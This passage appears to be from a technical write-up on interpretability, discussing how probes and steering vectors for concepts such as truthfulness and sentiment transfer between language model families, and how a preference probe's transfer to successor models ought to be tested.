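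Probes can also transfer between model families. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models. In all twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of a probe trained on the target model. Steering vectors transferred less reliably, keeping 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own steering vector. A probe's success on a new model is therefore not evidence that the matching steering vector will work there.

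All three concepts describe the text rather than the model. A request for help with killing a person is harmful whichever model processes it, so a probe that gave every request the same score on the successor as on the base model would pass. A preference probe that did this would be failing, because its scores would still track the base model's preferences. A test of a preference probe therefore needs successors whose choices differ from the base model's, and it should score the probe only on the tasks where those choices differ.
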